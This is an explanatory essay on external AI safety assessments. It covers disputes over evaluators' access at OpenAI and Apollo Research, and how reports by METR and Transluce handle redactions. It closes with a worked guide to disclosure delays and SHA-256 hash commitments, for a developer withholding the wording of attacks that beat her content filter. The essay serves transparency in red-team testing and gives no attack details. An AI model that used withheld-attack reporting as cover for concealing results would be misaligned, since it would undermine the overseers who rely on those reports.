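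Explaining its terms, OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. It says its procedures balance deep access with security and confidentiality. The Straits Times reports that AI companies also worry that evaluators could carry secrets to a rival. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* explains why OpenAI wants assessors, quoting its view that public reports give people a clearer picture of how companies manage risk. OpenAI adds that the assessments support its commitments under the voluntary White House accord on AI, which it signed in September.

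The fear of leaks is reasonable, and it can justify supervised devices or a waiting period before an evaluator joins a competitor. It is a weaker reason for OpenAI to choose whom the evaluators talk to, since if OpenAI trusts an evaluator to read its source code, it can presumably trust them to talk to an engineer. OpenAI's point about standards is fair for a first attempt, but Altman attached no such condition to his promise.

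The dispute became public in early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI was treating one part of one model's training as the whole assignment. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and that Apollo could ask for more. Chen was disappointed that Meinke had tried to influence the decision during the talks. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that neither side named a specific request OpenAI had refused, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Nightingale expects Apollo will probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

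To address this kind of argument, Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. The filter's reviewers could do the same in a few lines. If the tester asks to read the 62 blocked emails and the developer refuses because they are private, her report should include both the request and the reason for the refusal.

### Telling readers that something is missing

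A redaction does less harm when readers know about it and can judge how much it matters. METR (2025) handled one well after reviewing OpenAI's methods for testing gpt-oss, an open model. OpenAI had asked METR to remove one passage, which compared a published paper with an earlier draft, because OpenAI considers drafts confidential. METR described the passage in general terms, gave the reason for removing it and said that its own conclusions hadn't changed. Readers lost some evidence about how OpenAI had responded to advice, but they knew what kind of evidence it was.

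A longer report also needs a statement about the redactions it doesn't mention individually. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers four AI companies, states near the top that, except where noted, "there was no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". This covers every redaction the report doesn't note, so METR would have to explain any that somebody later found to be important.

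The developer's note could read:

I have withheld the exact wording of the attacks that beat version 0.5, because they may work on other filters. I will publish it on 1 June 2027. The report describes each kind of attack and how often it worked. I have also withheld the office emails, because they are private. With the office's permission, one reviewer read all 62 emails that the filter blocked and agreed with my descriptions of them. He also wanted to read the other 1,938, but the office refused. I left out nothing else that matters to the conclusions.

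When a report's author withholds material, readers have to trust her and the reviewer. She can reduce this reliance by giving the full report to someone outside her control. For example, Transluce will send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can question executives about evidence that the public never sees, and Transluce can take disputes to it directly. But the committee is part of OpenAI's governance, so a reader who distrusts OpenAI may not find this very reassuring.

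The developer could choose someone her critics trust, perhaps the sceptic who reviewed her draft. He would need permission to say publicly whether the short version is fair, and to release the full version if she misses her own deadline. Otherwise, she could postpone publication indefinitely and he could only object. He shouldn't receive the office emails, because sharing them with another person would increase the risk of a leak.

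Delay is often better than permanent redaction. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also lists disclosure periods among its protocols. A company can abuse a delay if it alone decides when the fix is ready, so the parties should set an end date at the start. For her own filter, the developer might allow herself 30 days, plus one extension if she announces it and explains why.

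### How a hash commitment works

If the developer promises to publish the attacks in June, readers may wonder whether she will change them first. She can rule this out by publishing a hash commitment now, which doesn't reveal the attacks but lets readers check in June that the text is unchanged.

A hash function is a public calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. One common function, SHA-256, always gives 64 characters. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string, or to find two files that give the same string.

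The developer would take these steps:

1. She finishes the full report, including the attacks, and saves it as a file that she won't touch again.
2. Her computer generates a long random value *r*, say 64 characters.
3. She joins *r* and the file *m* end to end and computes the hash *c* = SHA-256(*r* ‖ *m*), where ‖ means "followed by".
4. She prints *c* in the public report, with the date and a description of what it covers. She also emails it to both reviewers, so that she can't quietly replace it.
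5. She keeps *r* and the file secret, with a backup of each.
6. In June she publishes both. Anyone can join them, compute the hash and compare it with *c*.

She needs the random value because people might otherwise guess the hidden text. Suppose a published report hides only how many of 20 tasks the attacker broke. There are 21 possible answers, so a reader could put each one into the report, compute the 21 hashes and see which one matched, all in less than a second. With the random value included, the reader would also have to guess that value, which has about 10⁷⁷ possibilities.

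In step 1, she has to keep the exact file. Opening a report in a word processor and saving it again can change hidden data, and then the hash won't match even if the visible text is the same. A plain text file is safer. If she loses the file or the random value, she can never prove what she committed to.

She can also commit to each attack separately, with its own random value. If another company needs to see the third attack in March, she can reveal that one and prove it was on her original list, while the rest stay secret until June.

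A matching hash proves that the text existed by the date she published *c* and that she hasn't altered it since. It doesn't prove that the text is true, because if she invented a test result in January, the hash would still match in June.

Publishing a hash of a withheld file does not prove that the file is complete, because a researcher may have left out a bad result before hashing it. She could also prepare a flattering report and an unflattering one, publish their hashes in different places, and later reveal whichever report suits her. Readers should therefore accept only the hash in the public report, and the reviewers should check the full file before she publishes its hash.

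Test logs have the same weakness. If the researcher publishes a hash of her logs every evening, even when she has run no tests, she can't later edit a log without it failing to match its published hash. But she could have faked the log before hashing it, so an outsider would have to check that her logging program records every run.

A commitment also can't force anyone to publish. If METR and Redwood had printed a hash of their 61 pages in October, readers could confirm that nobody had edited the document since then if OpenAI ever released it, but OpenAI would still be free never to do so. The developer can guard against this by giving the file and the random value to the sceptic, who can publish both on 1 June if the developer doesn't.
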